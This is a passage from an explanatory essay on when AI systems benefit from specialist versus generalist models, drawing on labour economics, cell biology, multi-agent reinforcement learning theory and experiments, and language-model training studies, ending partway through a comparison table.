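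In this model, larger teams produce more per worker only because people with fewer tasks have more time to get good at each. If copies pool what they learn, their skill at a task depends on the total time they have all spent learning it, which can be the same however they divide the job. Output per worker then no longer depends on n. Becker and Murphy note that the efficient team in such a case has one member, as long as there are any coordination costs. The developer would therefore do best to run many instances in parallel, each doing the whole job. This assumes that the developer can combine what the instances learn, which may be difficult.

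Copies may well coordinate more easily than people do. Becker and Murphy think that traditional families could divide labor extensively because relatives cared about each other and so were less inclined to shirk. Copies with a single owner and no wages to bargain over might have a similar advantage, although Hanson expects clans of copied people to put their own members ahead of the firm. Easier coordination should lead copies to divide their work more finely than people would, but only where specialization still brings some gain.

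Becker and Murphy give an example of people specializing less when learning requires less investment. Many people take degrees in both law and economics, so an economist and a lawyer don't have to coordinate their research. Joint degrees are rarer in health economics because a medical degree requires a much larger investment. A developer pays for medical training once, however many instances use it, so every instance could have the skills of an economist, a lawyer and a doctor.

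### Limits that favor different weights

Copying a model doesn't increase how much knowledge it can hold. A Macmillan economics textbook explains that people divide knowledge among many brains and trade because each brain can hold only so much. Becker and Murphy report that at most 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States by the early 1990s, and attribute much of this kind of change to the growth of knowledge. They assume that adding to one person's knowledge eventually brings diminishing returns, and that specialization partly offsets this. If models face the same problem, a developer can train specialists with different weights or build a larger model.

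A model's limited size also complicates the claim that two skills take two training runs whether one model learns both or two models learn one each. The computing needed to train a standard model is roughly proportional to its number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. If two subjects had nothing in common, a model that covered both might need twice the weights and twice the data, and so four times as much computing as one specialist, while two specialists would together need only twice as much as one. Real subjects overlap, so the difference should usually be smaller, and a large model may already have room for both.

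Unused skills also add to the cost of running a model. A standard model uses all its weights for every token, so a company that uses one for tax returns also pays to run the weights that mainly help with poetry. A specialist with 10 billion weights needs about a tenth as much computing per token as a generalist with 100 billion. If the specialist does the job equally well, the company saves money on every token, however many copies it runs. The company can't get this saving by giving the generalist different instructions, because the saving comes from having fewer weights.

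Charles Babbage described a similar cost in 1832. As *Specialization and Exchange* explains, he argued that dividing labor lets an employer pay for exactly the skill each task requires. A worker who made whole pins would need enough skill for the hardest step and would earn a skilled wage even during steps a child could do. Babbage calculated that pins made this way would cost nearly four times as much in labor.

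Law firms do something similar when they give junior lawyers the easier parts of a case. In Garicano and Hubbard's data on US law offices in 1992, 45% of lawyers specialized in one field at offices with no associates (salaried lawyers who work under the partners), compared with over 80% at offices with at least one associate per partner. In their theory, expertise is worth acquiring only if the expert can use it often, so other people need to handle the simple problems. Copying mostly removes this reason, because the expert only has to be trained once. But a large model is still expensive to run, so a company could save money by having a small model answer the easy questions and pass on the hard ones. The two models would have different weights even if they covered the same subjects.

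### Limits that need only different contexts

Suppose the laboratory-software company uses a model with a million-token context window. It has 700,000 tokens of code and 600,000 tokens of biology papers, so no instance can read everything at once. The company can give the code to one instance and the papers to another, using the same weights for both.

Splitting the material also reduces computation. In a standard language model, the attention layers compare each token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with roughly the square of the length. Reading all 1.3 million tokens in one context would take about 845 billion comparisons in each pass through the material, while reading the code and the papers separately takes about 425 billion. But then neither instance sees connections between the code and the papers. Becker and Murphy describe the same problem among historians.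 Each could become an expert on a period of a few years, but they would then have to consult each other constantly, because events in one period are connected to those before and after.

Some knowledge is useful only in one place. In *The Equilibrium Organization of Labor*, workers who join a new plant first have to pay to learn about local conditions. If one AI instance finds that a particular pump overheats in July, it can leave a note for the other instances there. Copying the note to a thousand other plants would be easy but pointless. Instances at different plants will therefore have different contexts as long as the plants differ. They would need different weights only if the local knowledge were too large for notes or too hard to put into words, as the sound a pump makes before it fails might be.

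Private knowledge is different because others would often benefit from it. Becker and Murphy quote Friedrich Hayek, who described the economic problem as how to use knowledge "not given to anyone in its totality". They add that people gather specialized knowledge only when they have an incentive to, so weakening that incentive leaves less knowledge to share. Two rival drug companies might use the same model and keep their laboratory results from each other. If the results fit in context, both companies can keep using the same weights. If each company trains the model on its own results, it will probably keep the new weights private too, and the two models will become separate lineages.

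### What the body's cells can and can't show

Liver cells and nerve cells have nearly the same genome, much as instances in different roles can have the same weights. Chemical marks on and around the DNA help keep each cell's pattern of active genes stable, so a liver cell that divides produces more liver cells.

Some termites specialize less permanently. According to *Division of labour as key driver of social evolution* (2025), members of species that live inside the wood they eat typically move through all the colony's jobs as they age. In species that fetch food from outside, individuals develop along separate paths toward reproduction or support.

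Biologists have also worked out when natural selection favors this kind of division. *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups* (2021) finds three routes, of which the most studied is accelerating returns, where doubling the effort put into a task more than doubles the output. Suppose two cells have two tasks, and each cell's output at a task is the square of the share of its effort spent on that task. If both cells split their effort evenly, each task gets 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 units of output, compared with 1 unit if each cell takes one task. When output is instead the square root of effort, splitting gives each task about 1.41 units and specializing still gives 1, so generalists do better.

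Practice is a major source of accelerating returns for people, but copying largely removes this source. Background reading can also produce accelerating returns, on a smaller scale. An instance may get little done until it has read 200,000 tokens of documents, and much more afterwards. This is a reason to keep the instance on one job, but not to change its weights.

Cells are a poor guide to the resources a model uses on skills it doesn't need for a task. A liver cell stores the genes for a nerve cell's proteins without making them, so the unused genes take up few resources, but a standard model computes with all its weights whether or not they help with the task. Human red blood cells are closer to a small specialist model because they discard the nucleus and its genome as they mature, which leaves more room for the protein that carries oxygen.

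Most cells also can't write what they learn into a genome that other cells share, whereas a developer can train a model on what its instances discover. The immune system is a partial exception to the body's genetic uniformity, because it produces lineages with different genomes to prepare for unpredictable threats. Its B cells and T cells cut and rejoin parts of their DNA as they develop, which gives them millions of different receptors, and cells whose receptors match an invader multiply.

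Cells also share a genome for a reason that has little to do with efficiency. Cells with the same genes can pass them on by helping the body reproduce, and a lineage that mutates and grows at the body's expense is a cancer. So the body's genetic uniformity is weak evidence that uniform weights would be the most productive arrangement for AI. *Mutualism and division of labour* (Fewell and Bronstein, 2025) compares social groups with partnerships between species, where the partners are separate lineages. Reproduction aside, many of these partnerships involve far more physical specialization than social groups do.

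Differences in roles can also turn into inherited differences when nobody assigns the roles. *Evolution of heritable behavioural differences* (Vásárhelyi, Meszéna and Scheuring, 2015) models randomly chosen individuals who had to complete a joint task with two subtasks. Groups did best with a particular mix of the two, so whichever type was too rare had an advantage, and selection could maintain heritable differences in behavior. A company doesn't need different lineages to get the right mix, because it can tell one copy to write code and another to review it. Agents with many different owners that meet in a market may have nobody to assign their roles.

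## Under what conditions does theory favor a team of different agents?

A company can give copies of one model different jobs just by telling them to, but it still has to work out when that beats having every copy do the same thing. Researchers have studied this question with mathematics and simple simulations in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error to earn a reward, which they often share. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for turning what it observes into an action, and the policy is usually a small neural network. Researchers can give each agent its own network or have all agents share one, which lets them separate the effects of different behavior from the effects of different weights.

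### When uneven effort pays

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, consider N equally able agents and M tasks. Each agent has one unit of effort to divide among the tasks. An inner function T scores each task from the efforts that the agents put into it, and an outer function U combines the task scores into one reward for the team:

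R = U(T₁(a₁), …, T_M(a_M))

where a₁ lists every agent's effort on task 1, and so on. Neither function ever falls when somebody works harder, and it makes no difference which agent does the work.

In a homogeneous team, every agent divides its effort in the same way, for example three quarters to one task and a quarter to another. In a heterogeneous team, each agent can choose its own division. The heterogeneity gain is the difference between the best rewards that the two teams can get:

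ΔR = R_het − R_hom

In theory it can't be negative, because agents that are free to differ are also free to be the same.

Suppose four agents must fix four bugs in a program, and each agent has one unit of effort to divide among them. Each bug needs one programmer's full attention, so its score is the largest effort that any single agent puts into it. The team gets the average of the four scores. If the agents are identical, they all divide their effort the same way, so the four scores add up to 1 and the average is 0.25. If each agent specializes in a different bug, every score is 1 and so is the average. The heterogeneity gain is the difference between the two averages, 0.75.

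Now suppose that a task's score is the average effort that the four agents put into it. The four scores then add up to 1 however the agents share out the work. The team gets 0.25 with or without specialists, so the gain is zero.

When total effort is fixed, dividing it more unequally can raise the largest effort but doesn't change the average. A function is Schur-convex if making its inputs more unequal, while keeping their total the same, never lowers its value, and Schur-concave if doing so never raises its value. For example, four agents could put efforts of 1, 0, 0 and 0 into a task, or 0.25 each. The maximum is higher for the unequal efforts and is Schur-convex. The minimum is higher for the equal efforts and is Schur-concave. The average depends only on the total, so it is both. A function is strictly Schur-convex if its value always rises when the inputs become more unequal, and strictly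 Schur-concave if it always falls. The sum of squares is strictly Schur-convex, which is why the two cells whose output was the square of their effort did better by specializing.

Amir and colleagues prove three theorems for teams with at least two agents and two tasks:

- If every inner function is strictly Schur-convex and the team's reward always rises with each task score, then ΔR is above zero. The possible exception is when identical agents can do their best only by all putting everything into one task.
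- If every inner function is Schur-concave, then ΔR is zero.
- If the outer function is strictly Schur-convex, then ΔR is zero, provided that the task scores are never negative, are zero for tasks nobody works on, and always add up to the same total.

The first two proofs work by moving effort between agents while keeping each task's total effort fixed. With strictly Schur-convex inner functions, concentrating a task's effort in fewer agents raises its score. With Schur-concave inner functions, spreading the effort evenly over all the agents never lowers the score, and identical agents already spread it evenly. Under the conditions of the third theorem, the team does best when one task gets the entire score, and identical agents can achieve this by all working on that task.

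These are the gains for four agents and four tasks when each function is a minimum, an average or a maximum:

| A task's score | The team's reward | Gain if agents can split their effort | Gain if each agent must pick one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effort | Lowest task score | 0.75 | 1 |
| Largest effort | Average task score | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Largest effort | Highest task score | 0 | 0 |
| Average effort | Lowest task score | 0 | 0.25 |
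| Average effort | Average or highest task score | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest effort | Any of the three | 0 | 0 |

Specialists help most when one agent can complete a task and the team needs every task done. They don't help when the team needs only one success, because all the agents can then work on the same task. The gain of 0.25 arises instead because identical agents that can't split their effort all choose the same task and leave the other three undone.

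You can often tell which row a real task resembles. In the Colonel Blotto game, commanders divide their troops among battlefields, and only the total at each battlefield matters, so a team of commanders with different plans has no advantage over a team that shares one plan. In a foraging game where one agent can pick up an item alone, identical agents crowd around the same item, while different agents can collect several at once.

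### Tests in simulated games

Agents that have to learn may not find the best strategy, so Amir and colleagues trained teams with separate networks and teams with a shared network, and compared their rewards. In the simplest test, the agents observed nothing and played a one-step game with the scoring rules in the table. When each agent had to pick one task, all the gains matched the predictions exactly. When agents could split their effort, the two gains predicted to be 0.75 were 0.69 and 0.72, and the others were close to zero.

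In a longer game, agents moved toward goals, and being closer to a goal counted as more effort. Separate networks had a clear advantage only under the two scoring rules for which the theory predicts one. The gain was 0.21 when the reward was the lowest score for any goal, and 0.12 when it was the average score. Under the lowest-score rule, two agents sharing a network both headed for the midpoint between two goals, while two with separate networks took one goal each.

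Amir and colleagues also ran a game of tag in which two chasers pursued two escapees. The gain from using separate networks was 3.47 when the chasers earned rewards only after catching both. It was 0.36 when the reward was averaged over the two escapees, with a standard deviation of 1.44 across nine training runs, so that prediction remains uncertain. In football, the theory covered only part of the reward, because the agents also earned points for moving the ball toward the goal and away from a defender. Separate networks still gained 1.76 and 1.18 under the two rules that should favor specialists, and about zero under two rules that should not.

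As a further check, Amir and colleagues wrote a program that adjusted the goal game's scoring to maximize the advantage of separate networks. The program started with plain averages and changed the inner function to reward uneven effort and the outer function to reward even scores across tasks, as the theory predicts.

The measured gain was sometimes negative. In a one-step game with eight agents, the team succeeded only if everyone picked the same task, and teams with separate networks scored 0.75 less on average than teams with a shared one. Each separate network had to learn the common choice for itself. More training brought the difference back to zero, but giving agents different weights hurts performance when training is limited.

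### Identical networks can behave differently

The heterogeneity gain comes from agents behaving differently. It requires different weights only when identical networks can't behave differently. This was the case in the one-step games, where the agents observed nothing and the shared network had no input that distinguished one agent from another.

Amir and colleagues tested this in the goal game by giving agents that shared a network a sensor that detected other agents within a certain range. As they increased the range, the gain from separate networks disappeared, because even agents with identical weights could see each other and head for different goals.

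This result generalizes. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that one policy can be optimal for every agent if no two agents can ever observe the same thing, because the policy can then contain a separate rule for each agent's observations. Adding a different number to each agent's input meets this condition.

Agents that share a policy can do very badly if they have no number to tell them apart. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which the best result with a shared policy gets exponentially worse as the number of agents grows. Suppose ten agents all observe the same thing, and the team succeeds only if the first five press a red button and the others press a blue one. If they share a policy, their best option is to each choose a button at random, and they will succeed about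 once in 1,024 attempts. If each agent also observes its own number, they can share a policy and succeed every time.

Instances of a language model get something like these numbers from their instructions. One is told that it is the coder and another that it is the reviewer, so their inputs differ from the start. They may not even need different instructions. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) proposes that identical models could develop stable roles just because their memories diverge, although this is still a hypothesis.

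### When agents get in each other's way

Amir and colleagues' theory is about rewards, but physical limits, such as having only one oven, may also require agents to behave differently. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* that specialists do better when agents can't carry out the whole task in parallel. Their measure adapts Amdahl's law, a formula for how much extra processors speed up a program when part of it must run in sequence.

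Let fᵢ be the fraction of the total work time that subtask i takes, N the number of agents, and Bᵢ the number of agents that can do the subtask at once. The speed-up from adding the Nth agent is

S = 1 / Σ(fᵢ / sᵢ), where sᵢ = min(N, Bᵢ) / min(N − 1, Bᵢ)

and the sum runs over all the subtasks. With two agents, sᵢ is 2 if both can do the subtask at once and 1 if only one can. Suppose that a quarter of the work happens at a station with room for one agent. The second agent then speeds up the work by a factor of

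1 / (0.25/1 + 0.75/2) = 1.6

If half the work happens at a station that only one agent can use at a time, two generalist agents work only 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33 times as fast as one. Without such a station, they would work twice as fast. Mieczkowski and colleagues predict that agents will specialize more when this speed-up is low, because a second generalist adds less.

However, the formula doesn't calculate how fast specialists would be, and it assumes that the subtasks don't overlap. If half of each job needs the station, two generalists could take turns, with one using the station while the other does the rest of its own job. In principle, both would stay busy and together produce twice as much as one. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out overlapping subtasks and agents that switch roles. The formula is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb.

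Mieczkowski and colleagues tested it in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two agents fetch ingredients, cook soup and serve it. The agents had separate networks. To measure specialization, they compared how often each agent did things like putting onions in a pot or serving soup. A score of 0 meant both agents did the same mix of actions, and 1 meant they had no actions in common.

Their largest experiment covered 3,200 kitchens with different layouts, recipes and equipment. About 75% of the pairs scored at least 0.5, and the average score was 0.77 in kitchens with one pot and 0.57 in kitchens with two. Specialization was also greater where walls and counters forced the agents through narrow passages. The correlation between the predicted speed-up and specialization was −0.49, which is moderate and in the expected direction. One complication was that agents specialized more in larger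 kitchens even when the bottlenecks were the same.

Mieczkowski and colleagues then repeated the test with every kitchen on a five-by-five grid. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the predicted speed-up was enough to classify about 91% of the test cases correctly as high or low specialization. The share of specialist pairs fell to 58%.

To study the effect of size, they enlarged kitchens without changing the best strategy. For soup with three onions, this strategy was for both agents to do the same mix of work, but the agents rarely learned it. When the larger kitchens also gave the agents more space to explore, average specialization rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. When the agents couldn't reach the extra space, reward still tended to fall, but specialization showed no clear trend.

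The agents in the larger kitchens apparently specialized because it was easier to learn one part of the job than all of it. So in other experiments, a team that develops specialists during training may have failed to find a better strategy that uses generalists.

### Robots that evolve to specialize

Specialists can also lose because they are harder to train. In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robots that gather objects much as leafcutter ants gather leaves. The robots have to move objects from above a slope to a nest beyond its bottom. A generalist carries each object the whole way. Specialists can instead split the work between a dropper, which releases objects onto the slope so that they slide into a storage area, and a collector, which takes them from there to the nest. An evolutionary algorithm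 trained the robots' networks by repeatedly selecting good performers and making small random changes to their weights.

Pairs of generalists delivered more objects than pairs with one dropper and one collector. The specialists had to find and grasp each object twice, and a bad collector could waste a good dropper's work. The best dropper was in the worst pair because its partner kept circling on one side of the storage area. That partner had been one of the two best collectors in training, where it worked alone.

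The experiment was small, with three training runs for each type of robot. The generalists also got more computing time, about 10 days per run compared with about 2 days for each specialist run.

The same team found a different pattern when it varied the amount of training. In *The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) gave generalists up to 5,000 generations of evolution and split the same total between droppers and collectors. With two robots, the generalists did at least as well as the specialists up to 1,000 generations. This held for only 300 generations with four robots, 100 with six and 30 with eight. After that the specialists delivered more, although the difference was not always statistically significant in teams of two or six. The robots in this experiment pushed objects instead of grasping them, so the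 two studies are hard to compare directly. Still, the specialists in the earlier study probably lost at least partly because they had too little training.

In three of the five training runs with eight robots, the generalists also divided the work among themselves, even though they all had identical weights. Robots that started near the source became droppers, and robots that started near the storage area or the nest became collectors. They had no memory, so each robot kept to its role just by reacting to where it was.

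### Specialists that differ in what they know about each other

"Specialist" sometimes refers to an agent's information instead of its skills or its share of the work. Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, simulated groups of 2 to 16 agents that together controlled 32 variables. Each agent adjusted its own variables to improve the result, judging only from those variables and the variables of agents it could "interpret". Specialists could interpret few other agents, and generalists could interpret many. In the main experiment, all agents used the same search method.

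Groups with many generalists did better at finding new solutions, choosing between options and coordinating decisions that depended on each other. But when the agents had competing objectives, groups did better with mostly specialists and a few generalists to mediate between them.

Whether agents did better by ignoring one another also depended on how far they could search in one step. In groups of eight that could search 10% of each variable's range, agents that ignored one another reached an average score of 0.956, compared with 0.896 for agents that all interpreted one another. When they could search only 0.1% of the range, the agents that ignored one another did worse, scoring 0.628 compared with 0.674. Meluso and colleagues attribute this to the number of variables an agent has to consider. Knowing more variables helps an agent work out which direction leads to improvement over short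 distances, but over long distances each extra variable adds many more combinations to search.

These agents were simple search programs, so the figures are weak evidence about language models. But the study is a useful example of a group that benefits from differences in context alone. A developer could create either kind of group from one set of weights by choosing which messages each instance receives.

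### When separate weights help

One recent theory appears to favor different agents under almost all conditions. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (Artis, Akarca and Achterberg, 2026) models economies, ecosystems, brains and computer systems as groups of agents that produce what their environment demands. It concludes that the agents in any such system become more different from one another as the system optimizes its performance, up to a limit set by the variety of the work.

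Artis and colleagues' conclusion depends heavily on how they describe skill. They model each agent's ability as a bell curve that peaks at one kind of work. The combined ability of identical agents is the same curve, only taller, so it takes a group of different agents to match a demand with several peaks. But a large language model can be good at several unrelated things, so a group of copies can have several peaks too. Their principle would favor different weights only where a model's limited capacity forces it to give up one skill for another.

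Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, studied the choice between shared and separate weights more directly. They trained a single system, with either one network throughout or a different network for each phase, on problems whose phases each have their own rules or goals. They proved that a shared policy that can observe the phase can do anything a set of separate policies can, as long as network size is no constraint. Any advantage of separate networks must therefore come from how real networks learn.

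Separate networks had an advantage in some of the conditions tested. In one test, airborne communication platforms moved to follow crowds of users through 20 phases. The shared network did best when each phase lasted 100 steps, and separate networks did best when phases lasted 500 or 2,000. With phases of 500 steps, adding more phases made the shared network worse but had little effect on separate ones. Making the shared network larger didn't close the gap.

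Loussouarn and colleagues attribute the shared network's difficulty to what they call gradient dilution. Training a shared network averages the weight changes that would improve each phase. If these changes are equally large but in unrelated directions, their average points only partly in the direction that would improve any one phase. With M phases, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1/√M, which is 0.71 for 2 phases and 0.22 for 20. The measured values were close, at 0.675 and 0.195. Training on one phase did little to undo progress on the others, and methods designed to prevent such conflicts didn't help much.

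Separate networks had three main weaknesses:

- They wasted training when the phases were similar. In a test where a pendulum had to reach different angles, the shared network did best when the target angles were identical or only slightly different. Separate networks overtook it once the angles were about half as far apart as the test allowed.
- They needed more data, because each learned only from its own phase. When ten phases were identical and the total budget was 5 million steps, each separate network got about 500,000 and did much worse than the shared one. They needed at least 10 million steps in total to come close.
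- They could leave problems for the next network. In one maze, a network could choose between a goal worth slightly more and a goal that kept the next phase solvable. Separate networks took the more valuable goal in 90% of episodes and left the system trapped behind a wall. The shared network almost always chose the safe one.

These are small networks, but language models show signs of the same trade-off. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), two roles learned slightly faster with a shared adapter at first but did better with separate adapters later. Some of the disadvantage of sharing may be avoidable, since *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) reports that a shared adapter learned almost as fast as separate ones once training stopped overweighting the role with the shortest outputs.

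Agents should behave differently when each task needs only one agent and the team needs all the tasks done, or when they would otherwise wait for the same equipment. Copies of one model can do this if something in their contexts tells them apart. Different weights are justified in fewer cases. There must be enough data to train each specialist properly, and the roles must either differ enough to slow down joint training or together exceed one model's capacity. If the roles are similar, or if each agent's choices strongly affect what the next can do, a developer would probably do better to train one network and give its copies different instructions.

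## Does a specialist model outperform a generalist?

If a generalist did every job as well as a specialist, better performance would give a developer no reason to keep separate models. Researchers have run many contests between the two, but the contests measure different things. The laboratory-software company could test its biologist in three ways:

- It could train one model mostly on biology and another of the same size on biology and everything else. This comes closest to isolating the effect of specializing.
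- It could compare a small biology model with the best general model on the market. Buyers often face this choice, but the result also depends on the models' sizes and on which of them has seen the biology data.
- It could fine-tune a general model on biology and compare it with the original. This shows whether the extra training helped, but not whether the same data would have done as much good in a shared model.

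### What the "no free lunch" theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues support specialists by citing a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. In its exact form, the theorem is that any two methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

Suppose a program is told whether the first two of three switches are on and has to predict the third. Whatever it is told, two of the eight possible patterns remain, one with the third switch on and one with it off. Every prediction rule is therefore right half the time, averaged over all eight patterns. But if the three switches always match, the rule "same as the others" is right every time.

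Code and biology are more like the matching switches, because grammar, arithmetic and cause and effect matter in both. The theorem also compares learning methods, not trained models. If the company trained its coder, biologist and generalist with the same method and changed only the data, the theorem would not apply to a comparison of the three.

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument from limited resources is better support for specialists. They extend it to infinitely many tasks, where each task's share of the resources approaches zero, but nobody needs that many. For a finite number, the strength of the argument depends on how much each added task hurts the others and how much it helps them.

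### When a generalist gives nothing up

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, worked out which distinctions a model must draw to predict text as well as possible. A text can concern any of a finite number of situations, such as which of two enzymes a paper describes, and a model may treat some of these situations as the same. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Its lowest possible loss is

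L* = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X)

where Y is the next token, C is the context, W is the true situation and X is what the model retains about that situation. H(Y | C, W) is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the situation exactly. I(Y; W | C, X) is the excess loss, which comes from treating different situations as the same. Dalla Riva proves that the excess is zero exactly when the model merges only situations that call for the same predictions throughout its training data.

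The excess loss of a generalist trained on both code and biology is an average of its excess losses on the two subjects, neither of which can be negative. If the average is zero, the excess loss on biology must also be zero, so the generalist predicts biology text as well as any specialist could. But the generalist has to be more complex, because it must keep every distinction that matters for either subject, while a biology specialist can drop those that matter only for code.

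This result assumes zero excess loss, which real models don't achieve. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training reaches it, and tested the theory only on very small models. Specialists could therefore still outperform a generalist in practice when the generalist lacks the capacity or training to learn all the distinctions.

In this theory, a specialist will have excess loss on tasks that need finer distinctions than its training data did. Dalla Riva finds that learning from the context doesn't add to the distinctions a model with frozen weights can draw, so better instructions won't necessarily help. Fine-tuning can change those distinctions.

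### Why real generalists fall short

The simplest reason a specialist can outperform a generalist is that a model has limited capacity. Seto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) with invented phone books. Each book had 80,000 entries that paired six random letters with 22 random digits. They trained a model with 12.9 million weights on two books at once for part of the training budget, then made two copies and trained one on each book.

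When the books had half their entries or none in common, accuracy peaked with shared training at 20% to 40% of the budget. Beyond that range, accuracy fell toward zero because one model couldn't accurately memorize both books. Two books with no overlap contain about 11.7 million bits of digits, nearly one bit per weight. When the books were identical, more shared training always improved accuracy.

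Phone numbers are an extreme case, since knowing one is no help in remembering another. For ordinary text, Seto and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of models with 100 million to 2.7 billion weights. It includes a penalty for limited capacity:

E = Eₚ / [(1 + (N/Nₛ)^γ₁) · (1 + (Dₖ/Dₛ)^γ₂)]

N is the number of weights and Dₖ is the amount of training on one subject alone. The other symbols are constants estimated from the data. The penalty shrinks toward zero if the model is large enough or trains on the subject long enough. Seto and colleagues chose this shape in advance, so it is partly an assumption. But the full formula, fitted to models of up to 1.3 billion weights, closely predicted the losses of the 2.7-billion-weight models.

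Training on mixed data also favors common facts over rare ones, as the GenBank objector argued. In Dalla Riva's theory, a model that can't tell apart two equally common enzymes has to guess whenever the next word depends on which enzyme it is, and each guess adds one bit to its loss. If that happens in one prediction in a million in a generalist's data but one in a thousand in a specialist's, learning the difference reduces the specialist's average loss by a thousand times as much as the generalist's. Dalla Riva therefore predicts that pressure to keep a model simple will remove the least useful distinctions first.

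Training on different subjects can also pull a model's weights in different directions, as it did in Loussouarn and colleagues' shared networks. Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Intern-S1-Pro*, describes this problem in a model with a trillion weights that covers both science and general tasks. Chemical formulas and tables of measurements look very different from news and social media, and the laboratory warns that mixing them directly can confuse a model's reasoning. It rewrote much of the scientific data as ordinary sentences and added worked reasoning to bare numerical answers. It also began scientific and general training examples with different system instructions so that the model would learn them as separate contexts, which is a way of specializing within one set of weights.

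### What narrow training loses

Skills learned in one subject often help in another. Seto and colleagues found that language models trained on a single subject from the start did much worse than those that first trained on everything. Different language pairs can also share weights within one translation model. Shanghai AI Laboratory cites earlier work in which a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times as large as a model for one pair, but still smaller than hundreds of separate models would have been in total.

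Robots seem to benefit from shared training too. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), AutoLab, a research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, trained robot controllers for 12 simulated household tasks. A controller built on a general vision-language model, which handles images and text, completed 13% of its attempts. The figure rose to 21% when the model first learned to predict robot movements, and to 40% when the whole controller had first trained on 100 household tasks. Those 100 tasks included the 12, so part of the last gain may have come from extra practice.

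Narrow training can also make a model forget older skills, because fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for other things and nothing in the new data protects those skills. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) at DatologyAI studied this using a model with a billion weights and three specialist datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs.

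Baek and colleagues compared two ways of training a specialist model. In the usual one, the model trained on 200 billion tokens of general text and then on the specialist data alone. In the other, specialist data also made up between 0.1% and 5% of the original training, which at 5% meant repeating it about 33 times. The models that had seen the data early did better on the specialist subject after fine-tuning and forgot less general knowledge. The researchers explain that these models started closer to the goal, so fine-tuning had less to change.

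Mixing general text back in during fine-tuning is a common remedy for forgetting, and it helped the usual recipe in the music test, but the model still fell well short of one trained on the music data from the beginning. Very small datasets were an exception. With only 3 million tokens of music, a long training run repeated each piece so often that mixing the music in from the start could do more harm than good.

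The best specialist in these experiments therefore got at least 95% of its original training from general text. Adding the specialist data had little effect on how well the model predicted general text before fine-tuning, so a generalist's developer who had access to the same data could add it with little loss in that ability.

### Specialists and generalists of the same size

Seto and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a fair comparison of specialist and generalist language models. They sorted a large collection of web text into 16 groups by meaning and trained one model on all of it. Then they made 16 copies of that model and trained each further on a different group. A router used the start of each new text to pick the copy whose group was most similar. The generalist was a single model of the same size, trained on the full collection with the same total amount of computing.

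In one test, the models had 1.3 billion weights and the training budget was 720 billion tokens. The split version used 340 billion for shared training and divided the rest among the specialists, about 24 billion each. The specialists predicted text from five technical fields better than the generalist did. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, was 9.33% lower on average, with the largest gains in legal text and scientific papers. On eight general question-answering tests, specialists with 1.3 or 2.7 billion weights did 1.5% to 2% better than a single model of their size.

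These gains are fairly small, and the comparison was not completely even. Each answer came from a model of the same size, but the 16 specialists, with 1.3 billion weights each, had 20.8 billion in total. Some of their advantage probably came from this extra capacity. When the researchers kept only two specialists for each test, accuracy fell by about one percentage point if they chose the pair to suit that test, and by up to three if they used the same pair for every test.

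A larger generalist could make up most of the difference. A single model with 6.7 billion weights beat the 1.3-billion-weight specialists and came within 0.6% of the 2.7-billion-weight ones, on the same training budget. But if the generalist has to stay small, even a small gain may be hard to match. Seto and colleagues estimate that, at large budgets, it would need up to 50 times as much data to catch up with specialists of its own size.

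They also worked out when a developer should split a model into specialists. Because an extra token of shared training helps all 16 subjects and a specialist token helps only one, splitting is worthwhile once a specialist token improves its own subject more than 16 times as much as a shared token does. Larger models took longer to reach this point.

AutoLab found a bigger gain with robots. Across 100 household tasks, with ten attempts at each, a single shared controller succeeded in 27.20% of attempts. A bank of controllers with the same design, each trained on some of the tasks, succeeded in 40.60%. The bank completed 80 of the tasks at least once, compared with 70 for the shared controller.

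However, AutoLab chose a controller and execution settings for each task based on earlier tests. Two equally good training runs will usually have different strengths, so picking the better one for each task would raise the score even if neither run had specialized. AutoLab acknowledges that the gain combines specialization with these per-task choices, and that it has not yet tested specialized designs with equal numbers of weights and computing. The 13-point difference is therefore better read as an upper limit on what specialization contributed.

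### Small specialists against large generalists

Shanghai AI Laboratory compared its trillion-parameter generalist with Biology-Instruction, a specialist model for DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Both trained on the same biological information, though the laboratory reworded it into more fluent text for its own model. The generalist averaged 52.45 across 21 tasks, and the specialist averaged 39.24.

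| Task | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting how brightly a protein glows | 2.57 | 78.14 |
| Identifying an enzyme's function | 19.79 | 72.70 |
| Predicting a protein's stability | 60.25 | 60.82 |
| Predicting whether an RNA and a protein interact | 74.26 | 58.51 |
| Classifying RNA that doesn't code for proteins | 63.09 | 34.50 |

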